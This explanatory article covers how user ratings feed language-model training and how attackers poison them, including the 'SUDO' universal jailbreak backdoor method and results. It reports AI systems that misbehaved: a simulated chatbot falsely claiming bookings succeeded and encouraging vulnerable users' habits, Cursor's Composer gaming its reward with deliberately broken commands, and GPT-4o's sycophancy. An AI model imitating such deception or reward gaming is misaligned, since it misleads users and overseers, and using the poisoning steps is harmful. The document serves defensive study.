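# Poisoning of the user feedback that trains language models

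## How users' ratings are turned into training

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants collect users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two answers, and train later models on some of them. In feedback poisoning, an attacker submits dishonest ratings, or conversations written for the attack, to try to make the next version of the model repeat a false claim, learn a harmful habit or respond to a secret word.

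Preference feedback is a person's judgement of a model's answers, given by choosing between two answers or by voting one up or down. Deployment feedback is preference feedback and conversations from users of a released product, not from paid annotators. Anyone with an account can contribute deployment feedback. Whether a hostile contribution matters depends on fairly ordinary engineering between its submission and the next model release.

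### From the chat window to a dataset

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The language model that produces the answer, which researchers call the policy, assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws from them, so the same question may produce "three or four days" on most draws and "two weeks" on a few. Some products show one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and log the prompt, the answer and the vote. Some show two answers and ask for the better one, and log the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

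Few chatbot messages get a rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied heart reactions in Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, and found one on about 0.1 percent of the model's messages. They then assembled a million training examples and raised the share with a heart to 10 percent. This made hearts about a hundred times more common in the training set than in the traffic, and would have amplified dishonest hearts by the same factor.

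Developers also use signals that users don't intend as ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trains the models behind its user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, react with a heart, write a comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Most conversations never reach training, because there are too many of them. In the Meta pipeline that Nie and colleagues describe, software first filters the traffic for privacy and safety. It then removes near-duplicate prompts by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Finally, it adjusts the mix so that no single character supplies more than 3 percent of the conversations and at least 10 percent are opening exchanges. Paid annotators then answer questions about the quality of a response, rank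 alternative responses or rewrite bad ones. So the rice question might enter training with a rating from an annotator instead of the user who asked it. Nie and colleagues rely mainly on annotators' judgements because, in their experience, signals from live users stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, tried a light safety filter on the heart data, saw little benefit, and decided to do no major filtering and keep adversarial examples in. They relied on a separate safety score, applied later, to counteract anything wrong the model learned from the hearts.

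### Training the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a second model between the voter and the policy. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its estimate of how much people would like the answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard recipe. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible across the dataset:

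loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the reward model scores the correct answer, "three or four days", 2 points above "two weeks". Since σ(2) is 0.88, the model predicts that 88 percent of voters would pick the correct answer. If the user did pick it, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and training changes the scores only slightly. If a hostile user picked "two weeks", the gap between the chosen and rejected answers becomes −2 and the loss is about 2.13. Training then raises the score of "two weeks" and lowers the score of the correct answer.

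The dishonest vote also has a larger effect on the gap. The size of a pair's effect equals the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite vote, which is 0.12 for the honest vote and 0.88 for the dishonest one, about seven times as much. In a single training step, the most influential labels are therefore false ones on questions that the model has already mastered.

Honest votes on the same question counteract a false one, however. If nine users vote for the correct answer and one votes against it, the loss over all ten votes is smallest when the model predicts a 90 percent chance that a user prefers the correct answer, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2 points in that answer's favour. In general, the answer with more votes gets the higher score. If nobody else rates the question, only what the model has generalised from other questions can counteract the false vote.

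Honest voters often disagree too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of answers for how engaging they were. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with 71 percent of the unanimous verdicts but only 60 percent of randomly chosen single labels. Because honest voters disagree this much, an unusual vote is weak evidence of bad faith.

Single votes need a slightly different loss, since there is no rejected answer to compare with. Han and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a classifier. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and the answer being rated, and outputs the probability p that the answer will receive a heart. The loss is −log p if the answer received a heart and −log(1 − p) if it did not.

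### Training the policy

Before any of this, developers usually put the policy through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The result is the starting model for preference training. Three training objectives dominate the research on poisoned feedback, and all of them compare the policy with that starting model. The comparison is

g(y) = log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

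where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y for the prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. If training has left the answer's probability alone, g is zero. It is positive for an answer that has become likelier and negative for one that has become rarer.

#### PPO

Most published studies of poisoned RLHF use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

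the average of r(y) − β · g(y), over answers y that the policy itself produces.

The first term rewards answers with high scores. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, g is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in any one update.

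Rafailov and colleagues restate the known result that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the total is one. In the rice example, suppose the starting model produces "two weeks" once in 100 draws and the correct answer otherwise, and β = 1. If the reward model scores the correct answer 2 points higher, the wrong one falls to about 1 draw in 730. If false votes have reversed that gap, the wrong answer rises to about 7 percent. Halving β, which loosens the penalty, raises it to 36 percent, though a looser penalty also strengthens the effect of an accurate reward model.

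Under PPO, the user's vote helps train the reward model, which then scores new answers that the user has never seen. The policy never trains directly on the text that the user voted on. The prompt may be reused, though. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume that developers draw the prompts for PPO from the same collection used to train the reward model. They take this practice from earlier work at Anthropic.

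#### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. They noticed that the formula for the best policy can be turned round: any policy implies a set of scores, namely β times g, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting β · g in place of r in the reward-model loss gives

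loss = −log σ( β · g(chosen) − β · g(rejected) )

DPO trains the policy to raise the probability of the chosen answer, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected answer. At the start, both values of g are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. If a hostile user has chosen "two weeks", training makes those exact words more likely, with no reward model in between that could weaken or override the vote.

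#### KTO

Both losses so far need pairs, and a thumbs-up is not a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single votes, on the grounds that companies can gather these faster, more cheaply and in far greater numbers. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each vote the loss is

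upvoted answer: a · ( 1 − σ( β · (g(y) − z) ) )

downvoted answer: b · σ( β · (g(y) − z) )

KTO rewards the policy for raising upvoted answers above the reference point z and lowering downvoted ones below it. The reference point is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. The weights a and b let a developer correct for having many more upvotes than downvotes, or the reverse.

The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. A vote therefore has the most effect on an answer whose probability has changed by about the average amount, which is the reference point, and its effect fades as the change gets further from that point in either direction. In DPO, by contrast, a badly misranked pair still has its full effect on training.

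Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90 percent fewer upvoted examples. KTO is the natural choice for a product that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used it for the main experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* on what a single user can teach a model.

### From a trained model to a released one

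Production systems are more complicated than these formulas because developers mix several reward signals, swap one algorithm for another and use models to check each other's output. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts from users. They fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight for hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 led to 9.7 percent more hearts than a weight of 0, and a weight of 0.3 led to 28 percent more.

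The highest setting also made the model say goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of the model's responses containing the word rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent at the middle setting and 2.8 percent at the highest, and some of these goodbyes came in the middle of a conversation. Without any attack, a small pattern in how people vote had passed through a reward model and changed how the model talked to real users, even though two other reward models were also used in training. This is about the most direct public evidence that users' votes can change a deployed model's behavior.

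Nie and colleagues found that users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs comes to favour long answers over questions. Users also vote at the end of conversations, when pleasantries are common. For these reasons, the team uses the thumbs-up predictor as an extra score in rejection sampling rather than to guide reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to a user's prompt, scoring models rank them, and the best one becomes an SFT example if it clears a threshold. Votes therefore still have some influence on which answers the next model imitates.

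OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks a new model goes through before release: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and finally an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small group of users receives the new model, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. For their A/B tests, Nie and colleagues usually gave 10 percent of traffic to the new model and 10 percent to the old one for a week. User reactions can therefore affect both the model's training and the decision to release it. After the release, users rate the new model's answers as well.

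### Poisoning and its vocabulary

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has supplied or altered in order to change the trained model. Poisoning means getting such examples into the training set. The vote for "two weeks" is a poisoned example if the user meant to mislead, but an error if the user believed that rice keeps for two weeks. The loss is calculated the same way in both cases.

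A trigger is a word or phrase that activates behaviour the model otherwise does not show, and that behaviour is called a backdoor. To create one, an attacker would put an unusual word into every poisoned prompt and vote for the bad answer only on those prompts. Few honest users type the word, so few honest votes counteract the attacker's, and the finished model looks normal to anyone who tests it without the trigger. Plenty of poisoning needs no trigger, for example when an attacker wants every user to be told that rice keeps for two weeks.

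The poisoning rate is the share of a training set that is poisoned. In Rando and Tramèr's set, 0.5 percent was 212 conversations and 10 percent was 4,253. Hillel and colleagues used 2,000 examples in the experiment where they first taught a model about an invented animal, so their 10 percent was only 200. A rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of all training data, all preference feedback, or only the votes that survived selection. In Han and colleagues' set of a million examples, 1,000 false hearts would be 0.1 percent of the data but 1 percent of the hearts.

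The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Researchers measure an attack's success in ways that are not interchangeable. For open questions, Hillel and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer contained the planted content, and counted those that did. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how far probability had shifted towards the planted option. Rando and Tramèr scored harmfulness with a reward model trained on clean data, which gives a score on a scale rather than a count.

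Poisoning changes a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so its effects reach everyone who uses the newly trained version, including people who never see the attacker's text. Two better-known attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections, work through the text given to a finished model and leave its weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. Poisoning is slower and less certain than either, because the attacker must wait for the next round of training and the poisoned examples may not be selected for it.

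### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has disclosed that it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT in an April 2025 update that made GPT‑4o flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

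Anthropic's policy is similar. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user gives a thumbs up or down in one of its consumer products, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The company removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but it may still train on conversations that people rate in them. The owners of a business account can switch the rating buttons off.

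User prompts can affect training even without ratings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, paid labellers wrote the example answers and supplied the preferences, but the prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage came only from users (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*).

The shortest loop on record between user feedback and training is at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains directly on those reactions. In its simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model does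 best by showing one only when p is at least 0.25. Tab was then handling more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction into reward signals, updates the weights, runs its evaluations and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They discuss at some length how the model gamed its reward, but not how users might game it. At one point Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples and so never penalized it for them.

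Cursor's practice may well be unusual. Its engineers wrote in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months, but they cited no source.

The published descriptions omit the details that would be most useful to an attacker or to anyone assessing the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what they may do with a rated conversation, but in these documents they do not state what fraction of votes they use, how they select them, how much weight votes get relative to other signals, or whether one account's votes are capped. Meta's researchers are more open about method, but the selection rules that Nie and colleagues list include a cap for each character and none for each user. Cursor has published a simplified reward for Tab and says that the real one is more complicated.

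## Who counts as an attacker and what each attacker can control

Since training treats a malicious vote and a mistaken one identically, only the voter's intentions distinguish an attack from an error.

Adversarial feedback is preference feedback, or a conversation, that someone submits to change later models while misrepresenting their opinion of the answer, their reason for asking, or how many people agree with them. The definition requires both intent and misrepresentation because many honest users also vote to improve the next model, and many people rate answers insincerely without trying to influence it.

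A definition based on wrong labels would miss some attacks, although it would be easier to apply. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label poisoning, in which every example the attacker alters still has the label that a human judge would consider correct. The definition would also miss an attacker who supplies only prompts, because that attacker casts no votes and so provides no labels.

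### Hard cases

A user who upvotes an answer saying cooked rice keeps for two weeks, hoping to make people ill, is clearly an attacker. A company that tells its staff to upvote every answer mentioning its soft drink is almost as clearly one. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists marketing teams among the people with a strong incentive to poison preference data. The staff's votes are adversarial feedback even if they harm nobody, because the staff would upvote an answer that mentions the drink however bad the rest of it was, so their votes misrepresent what they think of the answer. This is so even if every upvoted answer is true and the staff love the drink.

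An organised campaign by people who sincerely want to change the model is harder to classify. Suppose a patients' group believes that a chatbot dismisses their illness, and asks its 5,000 members to downvote dismissive answers. The members intend to change the model, but they don't misrepresent anything, so their feedback is not adversarial even if they are wrong about the medicine. If each member opens ten accounts to vote, the feedback becomes adversarial because it makes 5,000 people look like 50,000.

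In an intermediate case, the organisers might hand out prompts that the members would never have typed themselves. A strict reading of the definition covers this too, since it misrepresents why people asked. That seems a little harsh, because a conscientious tester also asks questions only to see how the model does. A developer may still want to give such a campaign less weight, but that decision is more about whose opinions should shape the model than about security.

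*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons why users might reward bad behaviour. They may enjoy having their views confirmed, rate an answer before its consequences appear, fail to see everything the chatbot did, or deliberately steer the model towards harm. Only users in the last group count as attackers, which excludes careless voters and users who honestly prefer flattery.

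Intent matters because attackers adapt. They can choose questions that few others rate, and can change tactics when a developer adds a filter. Careless votes, by contrast, tend to scatter over many questions, where honest votes outnumber them. A shared taste for flattery doesn't cancel out, but nobody is trying to hide it, and a developer who measures flattery can find it. The developer has to infer intent, though, from votes and account records alone.

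### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of users corrupting an AI system, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a teenage girl, and took it offline the next day after it had posted racist and antisemitic tweets. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) reports that Tay was programmed to learn from its interactions. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

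Tay also had a simpler weakness. It would repeat whatever a user asked it to, which requires no learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, and many of the nastiest were copies that users had requested. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) dates one user's discovery of the repeat command to about 16:50, and the first instructions on the message board 4chan to five minutes later.

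Commentators disagree about whether Tay learned from users or only repeated their words on command. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a security blog, argues that users exploited the command and that the supposed examples of learning amount to a few illogical exchanges. Exploring Possibility Space argues that the repeated phrases entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says that Tay both echoed users on command and absorbed some of their language.

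The best-known evidence that Tay learned from users is an exchange in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay brought up Hitler unprompted, but the remark might have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay. Showing that users taught it would require tracing a phrase from one person's messages to a later reply to someone else, and The Verge did not do this for any of its examples. It also found no consistent change of opinion, since within 15 hours Tay had both insulted feminism and said it loved feminism.

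The repeat command explains many of Tay's worst tweets. It is plausible but unproven that Tay also learned from its users. Hostile users did set out to corrupt Tay, but they did so openly and by sending text. Tay is therefore poor evidence of what dishonest ratings can do to a model whose developer selects the data and tests each version before release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o mentions no attacker. The company began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

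It is unclear how much the users' votes contributed. The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Its account includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

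The failure of the release checks is better documented. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training, so it was poorly suited to exposing a fault in those ratings.

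This matters for deliberate attacks because it shows that ordinary users' votes can influence a flagship model and that a harmful change can pass the release checks. But an attacker would be at a big disadvantage without the same support from other users. Many users probably favoured agreeable answers independently of each other, and few honest votes would have opposed them.

### A vulnerable 2 percent

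Williams and Carroll ran simulations to test whether a small group can change a model when most users vote sensibly. They used language models as the users because repeatedly releasing a model and retraining it on real people's votes would have been expensive and, in some scenarios, unethical.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated chatbot for the next round. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with harmful habits. In others it booked tickets, advised people who were considering something risky, or answered political questions.

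When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed and users could not see the error. They disliked being told about it, so the policy learned to say the booking had gone through.

The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their habits. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. Smaller fractions barely weakened the effect. It also persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so the policy could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

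Some invented ratings show why this happens. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Giving everyone sound advice averages 7.94, and giving everyone encouragement averages 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users averages 8.02, the highest of the three. The majority's ratings don't prevent this bad behaviour, because they come from different conversations.

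The selection rule may have magnified the small advantage of 0.08 points. The top group was a sixteenth of the conversations, or 6.25 percent. If the selection ran over all users together and every gameable user's conversation reached the top group, that 2 percent of users would have supplied 32 percent of the thumbs-up examples.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without a malicious attacker and is triggered by the user's description. Like a deliberate backdoor, it was hard to detect with general tests. The policy trained with 2 percent of users gameable scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity.

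Two attempts at prevention also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of each training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

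The simulations show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would in a real product. Simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones, and a booking tool that never works is artificial. User feedback also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not unique to Llama.

A small group can teach a model a behaviour without outvoting the majority, provided that the group's prompts have something in common that other prompts lack. The majority then never see the behaviour, so this doesn't help an attacker who wants to spread a false claim to everyone, such as that rice keeps for two weeks. However, the harmful behaviours consistently spread between topics within a setting, such as from one kind of ticket to another, and often spread between settings too.

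### Levels of access

Attackers differ in how much of a training example they control: the prompt, the one or two answers, and the label that rates them.

The attacker with the least access can only supply prompts. Chen and colleagues study this case. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers the attacker's prompts and an uncorrupted reward model scores the answers, so the attacker needs to find prompts for which the reward model gives a bad answer a high score.

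A thumbs-up button lets an attacker control the label as well. Hillel and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the prompt and casts the vote, while the model writes the answer. The attacker can upvote only answers the model produces, but can word the prompt to make a desired answer much more likely.

When feedback is a choice between two answers, a single click promotes one and demotes the other. Rando and Tramèr imagine a paid annotator who writes harmful prompts and then deliberately picks the more harmful of two answers. This annotator has an advantage over a chat user because both answers come from a model without safety training, which produces harmful text fairly readily. A chat user normally talks to a released model that has been trained to refuse. The developer can reduce the annotator's access by having one person write the prompts and another compare the answers. Rando and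 Tramèr mention this precaution, but the Anthropic project their scenario is based on did not explore it.

An attacker who can edit an existing dataset can flip its labels. This attacker can read all the pairs and choose the most useful ones to flip, but adds no new answers. RankPoison, a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues that Baumgärtner and colleagues describe, flips selected pairs so that the reward model favours longer answers. Rando and Tramèr's experiment is also closer to label flipping than to the annotator they imagine. They took conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels. The people who wrote those prompts were not attackers, and the answers were written before the trigger was added.

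The most powerful attackers write the answers as well. In *Best-of-Venom*, attackers insert complete pairs into public datasets, with answers that praise or criticise a chosen company or group. According to Hillel and colleagues, PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, also assumes control of both the prompt and the answer. Hillel and colleagues run a version of their own attack with this access to see how much more it achieves than votes alone.

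None of these attackers controls the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call attacks on the procedure model poisoning, to separate them from data poisoning.

The table shows which kinds of access different people usually have.

| | Write prompts | Vote on a sampled answer | Choose between two answers | Flip existing labels | Write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Yes | Yes | If the product shows two | No | No |
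| Paid annotator | In some projects | In some projects | Yes | No | If the job includes writing or correcting answers |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a copy they publish | Yes |

The boundaries between these roles are less firm than the table suggests. Stanford Human Preferences, one of the datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, has 349,000 training pairs derived from Reddit posts and the votes on them. Anyone with a Reddit account could have written and voted on answers that ended up in it, without being an annotator or knowing that the dataset existed. A paid annotator who rewrites bad answers, as some of Meta's do, may also have more control than one who only compares answers.

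How widely a result applies also depends on the access the attack requires. Anyone whose prompts reach training can carry out an attack that needs only prompts. If an attack needs specially written answers, the result is much weaker evidence about what chat users can do, because they would first have to get the model to produce those answers.

### The argument in six premises

For a chat user to poison a later model with votes, all six of the following have to be true.

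1. **The votes reach training.** Cursor and Meta have trained on users' reactions. For ChatGPT and Claude, an outsider can't calculate the chance that a particular vote counts.

2. **The attacker can get the wanted answer sampled.** If the model produces it once in 100 attempts, 200 upvotes require about 20,000 attempts. A prompt that raises the chance to one half reduces this to about 400. The difficulty depends on the answer, since a model will more readily repeat a false claim about an invented animal than give instructions it has learned to refuse.

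3. **Training absorbs it.** With PPO this takes two steps, because the vote has to change the reward model before it can change the policy.

4. **It carries over to other users' prompts.** The prompts that an attacker writes to obtain a false answer may look nothing like an ordinary question. If the model learns the answer only for those odd prompts, the attack affects nobody. A backdoor needs less, since the behaviour only has to carry over to other prompts that contain the trigger.

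5. **The number needed is attainable.** A few hundred votes are within one person's reach, but a fixed percentage of a very large dataset may not be. The scarcity of honest votes helps the attacker. When users react to only one message in a thousand, as with hearts in Meta AI, someone who reacts to every answer casts as many votes as ordinary users do over a thousand times as many messages.

6. **It survives filtering and later training.** The developer may remove duplicates, limit each account, reject harmful conversations or train further on clean data. Fendley and colleagues use the term persistence for how well an attack withstands further training and defences.

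If any one of these premises is false, the attack fails, although a different attack might still succeed. People with more access can skip some steps. For example, a dataset contributor who writes the answers does not need to sample them, but still depends on a developer choosing that dataset.

The premises also interact, so separate evidence for each one does not show that a single attack can satisfy them all. An attacker who repeats one prompt hundreds of times may obtain enough votes, but the developer's duplicate filter may then remove most of them. Varying the prompts would help more votes get past the filter and might help the behaviour carry over to other prompts, but some of the new wordings may produce the answer the attacker wants less often.

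## Secret trigger words that switch off refusals

In November 2023 Rando and Tramèr set out to build a universal jailbreak backdoor, in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including kinds absent from the poisoned data. Other backdoors can be as narrow as one false answer to one question. They compare the backdoor to sudo, the command that gives a Unix user an administrator's powers, and in most of their experiments the trigger was the word "SUDO".

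Attackers have to search for ordinary jailbreaks, and one that works for one request may fail for the next. With this backdoor, an attacker can add the trigger word to any request and get an answer.

### How the attack works

On the 2022 Anthropic project that the attack is modelled on, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour and picked the more harmless of two answers. The hostile annotator follows the same routine with two changes:

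1. At the end of each harmful prompt, the attacker adds the trigger.
2. When the two answers appear, the attacker picks the more harmful one.

The developer's own training does the rest. It begins with the reward model. Honest annotators have favoured the harmless answer on thousands of prompts without the trigger, and the attacker has favoured the harmful answer on every prompt with it. The easiest way for a reward model to fit both sets of labels is to reverse its judgement whenever the trigger appears. The attack on the reward model has worked if two inequalities hold for harmful prompts in general:

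r(prompt, harmless answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)

r(prompt + trigger, harmless answer) < r(prompt + trigger, harmful answer)

Here r is the reward model's score. The second inequality is the backdoor. Because the first also holds, a developer who tests the reward model on ordinary comparisons will find nothing wrong.

PPO then trains the policy on prompts that include the attacker's. When a prompt contains the trigger, harmful answers now receive higher rewards than refusals, so training makes them more likely. The attacker hopes the policy will generalize from these prompts and comply with any request that ends in the trigger.

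### Reversing the reward model

To simulate this annotator, Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the part of Anthropic's public dataset that annotators had judged for harmlessness, about 42,500 comparisons. They used Meta's open LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first applied SFT to each model on the preferred answers, then used a copy with an extra output layer as the reward model.

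The researchers tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons that it had not trained on, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model scored the harmless answer higher. A successful attack lowers accuracy when the trigger is present and leaves it unchanged when the trigger is absent.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
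|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The lowest poisoning rate amounted to 212 comparisons. (One line of the paper misprints the rate as 0.05 percent.) This lowered the smaller model's accuracy with the trigger from 73.3 to 42.5 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74 percent.

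A reward model that took no account of harm would score about 50 percent, so 42.5 percent means that the trigger reversed more verdicts than it left alone. A complete reversal would bring accuracy down to about 26 percent, not zero, because the model's verdicts already differ from the annotators' on about 26 percent of pairs without the trigger, and flipping every verdict would make those pairs match. At 10 percent poisoning the model scored 27.2 percent, which is almost a complete reversal. With the 212 comparisons, accuracy had already fallen roughly two thirds of the way to that level.

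The score gaps show the same pattern. At higher poisoning rates, the trigger made the reward model most strongly favour the harmful answer in the pairs where it had most strongly favoured the harmless one. The model seems to have learned to reverse its scores in response to the trigger, rather than merely being confused by it.

Later work on the same model supports that reading. Rando and Tramèr published their poisoned models, which also lets other researchers practise finding triggers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reuses the 7B reward model with 10 percent poisoning and tests the trigger on factual questions. With "SUDO" in the prompt, the model switched from preferring the right answer to preferring the wrong one on trivia such as which US state grows the most peaches. Its preference training had covered only harmlessness, so the reversal had spread well beyond the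 subject of the poisoned labels. The test set contains only cases in which the trigger changed the model's preference, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Does the choice of trigger or example matter?

The choice of trigger hardly matters, at least for the reward model. Rando and Tramèr tried six other strings, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a long invented word, and the reward model's accuracy fell similarly for all of them. So developers can't assume the trigger will be long, rare or strange.

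One would expect the choice of examples to matter more, because an attacker who flips comparisons at random will waste many of them on pairs of answers that differ little in harm. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the same Anthropic data in which the question is why some people decline COVID-19 vaccines, and neither answer would hurt anyone. Swapping the labels there can teach a reward model very little about harm.

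Rando and Tramèr also simulated an attacker with inside knowledge, who poisons only the pairs with the largest difference in harm according to a clean reward model. The inside knowledge helped surprisingly little. At 0.5 percent poisoning, this attacker did worse than random selection, lowering accuracy only to 49.1 percent. At 3 percent the insider did better, lowering accuracy to 29.0 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for random selection, and at 5 percent the two did equally well. An attacker who poisoned only conversations about murder did even worse at 0.5 percent poisoning, with accuracy at 54.4 percent, but had caught up by 1 percent.

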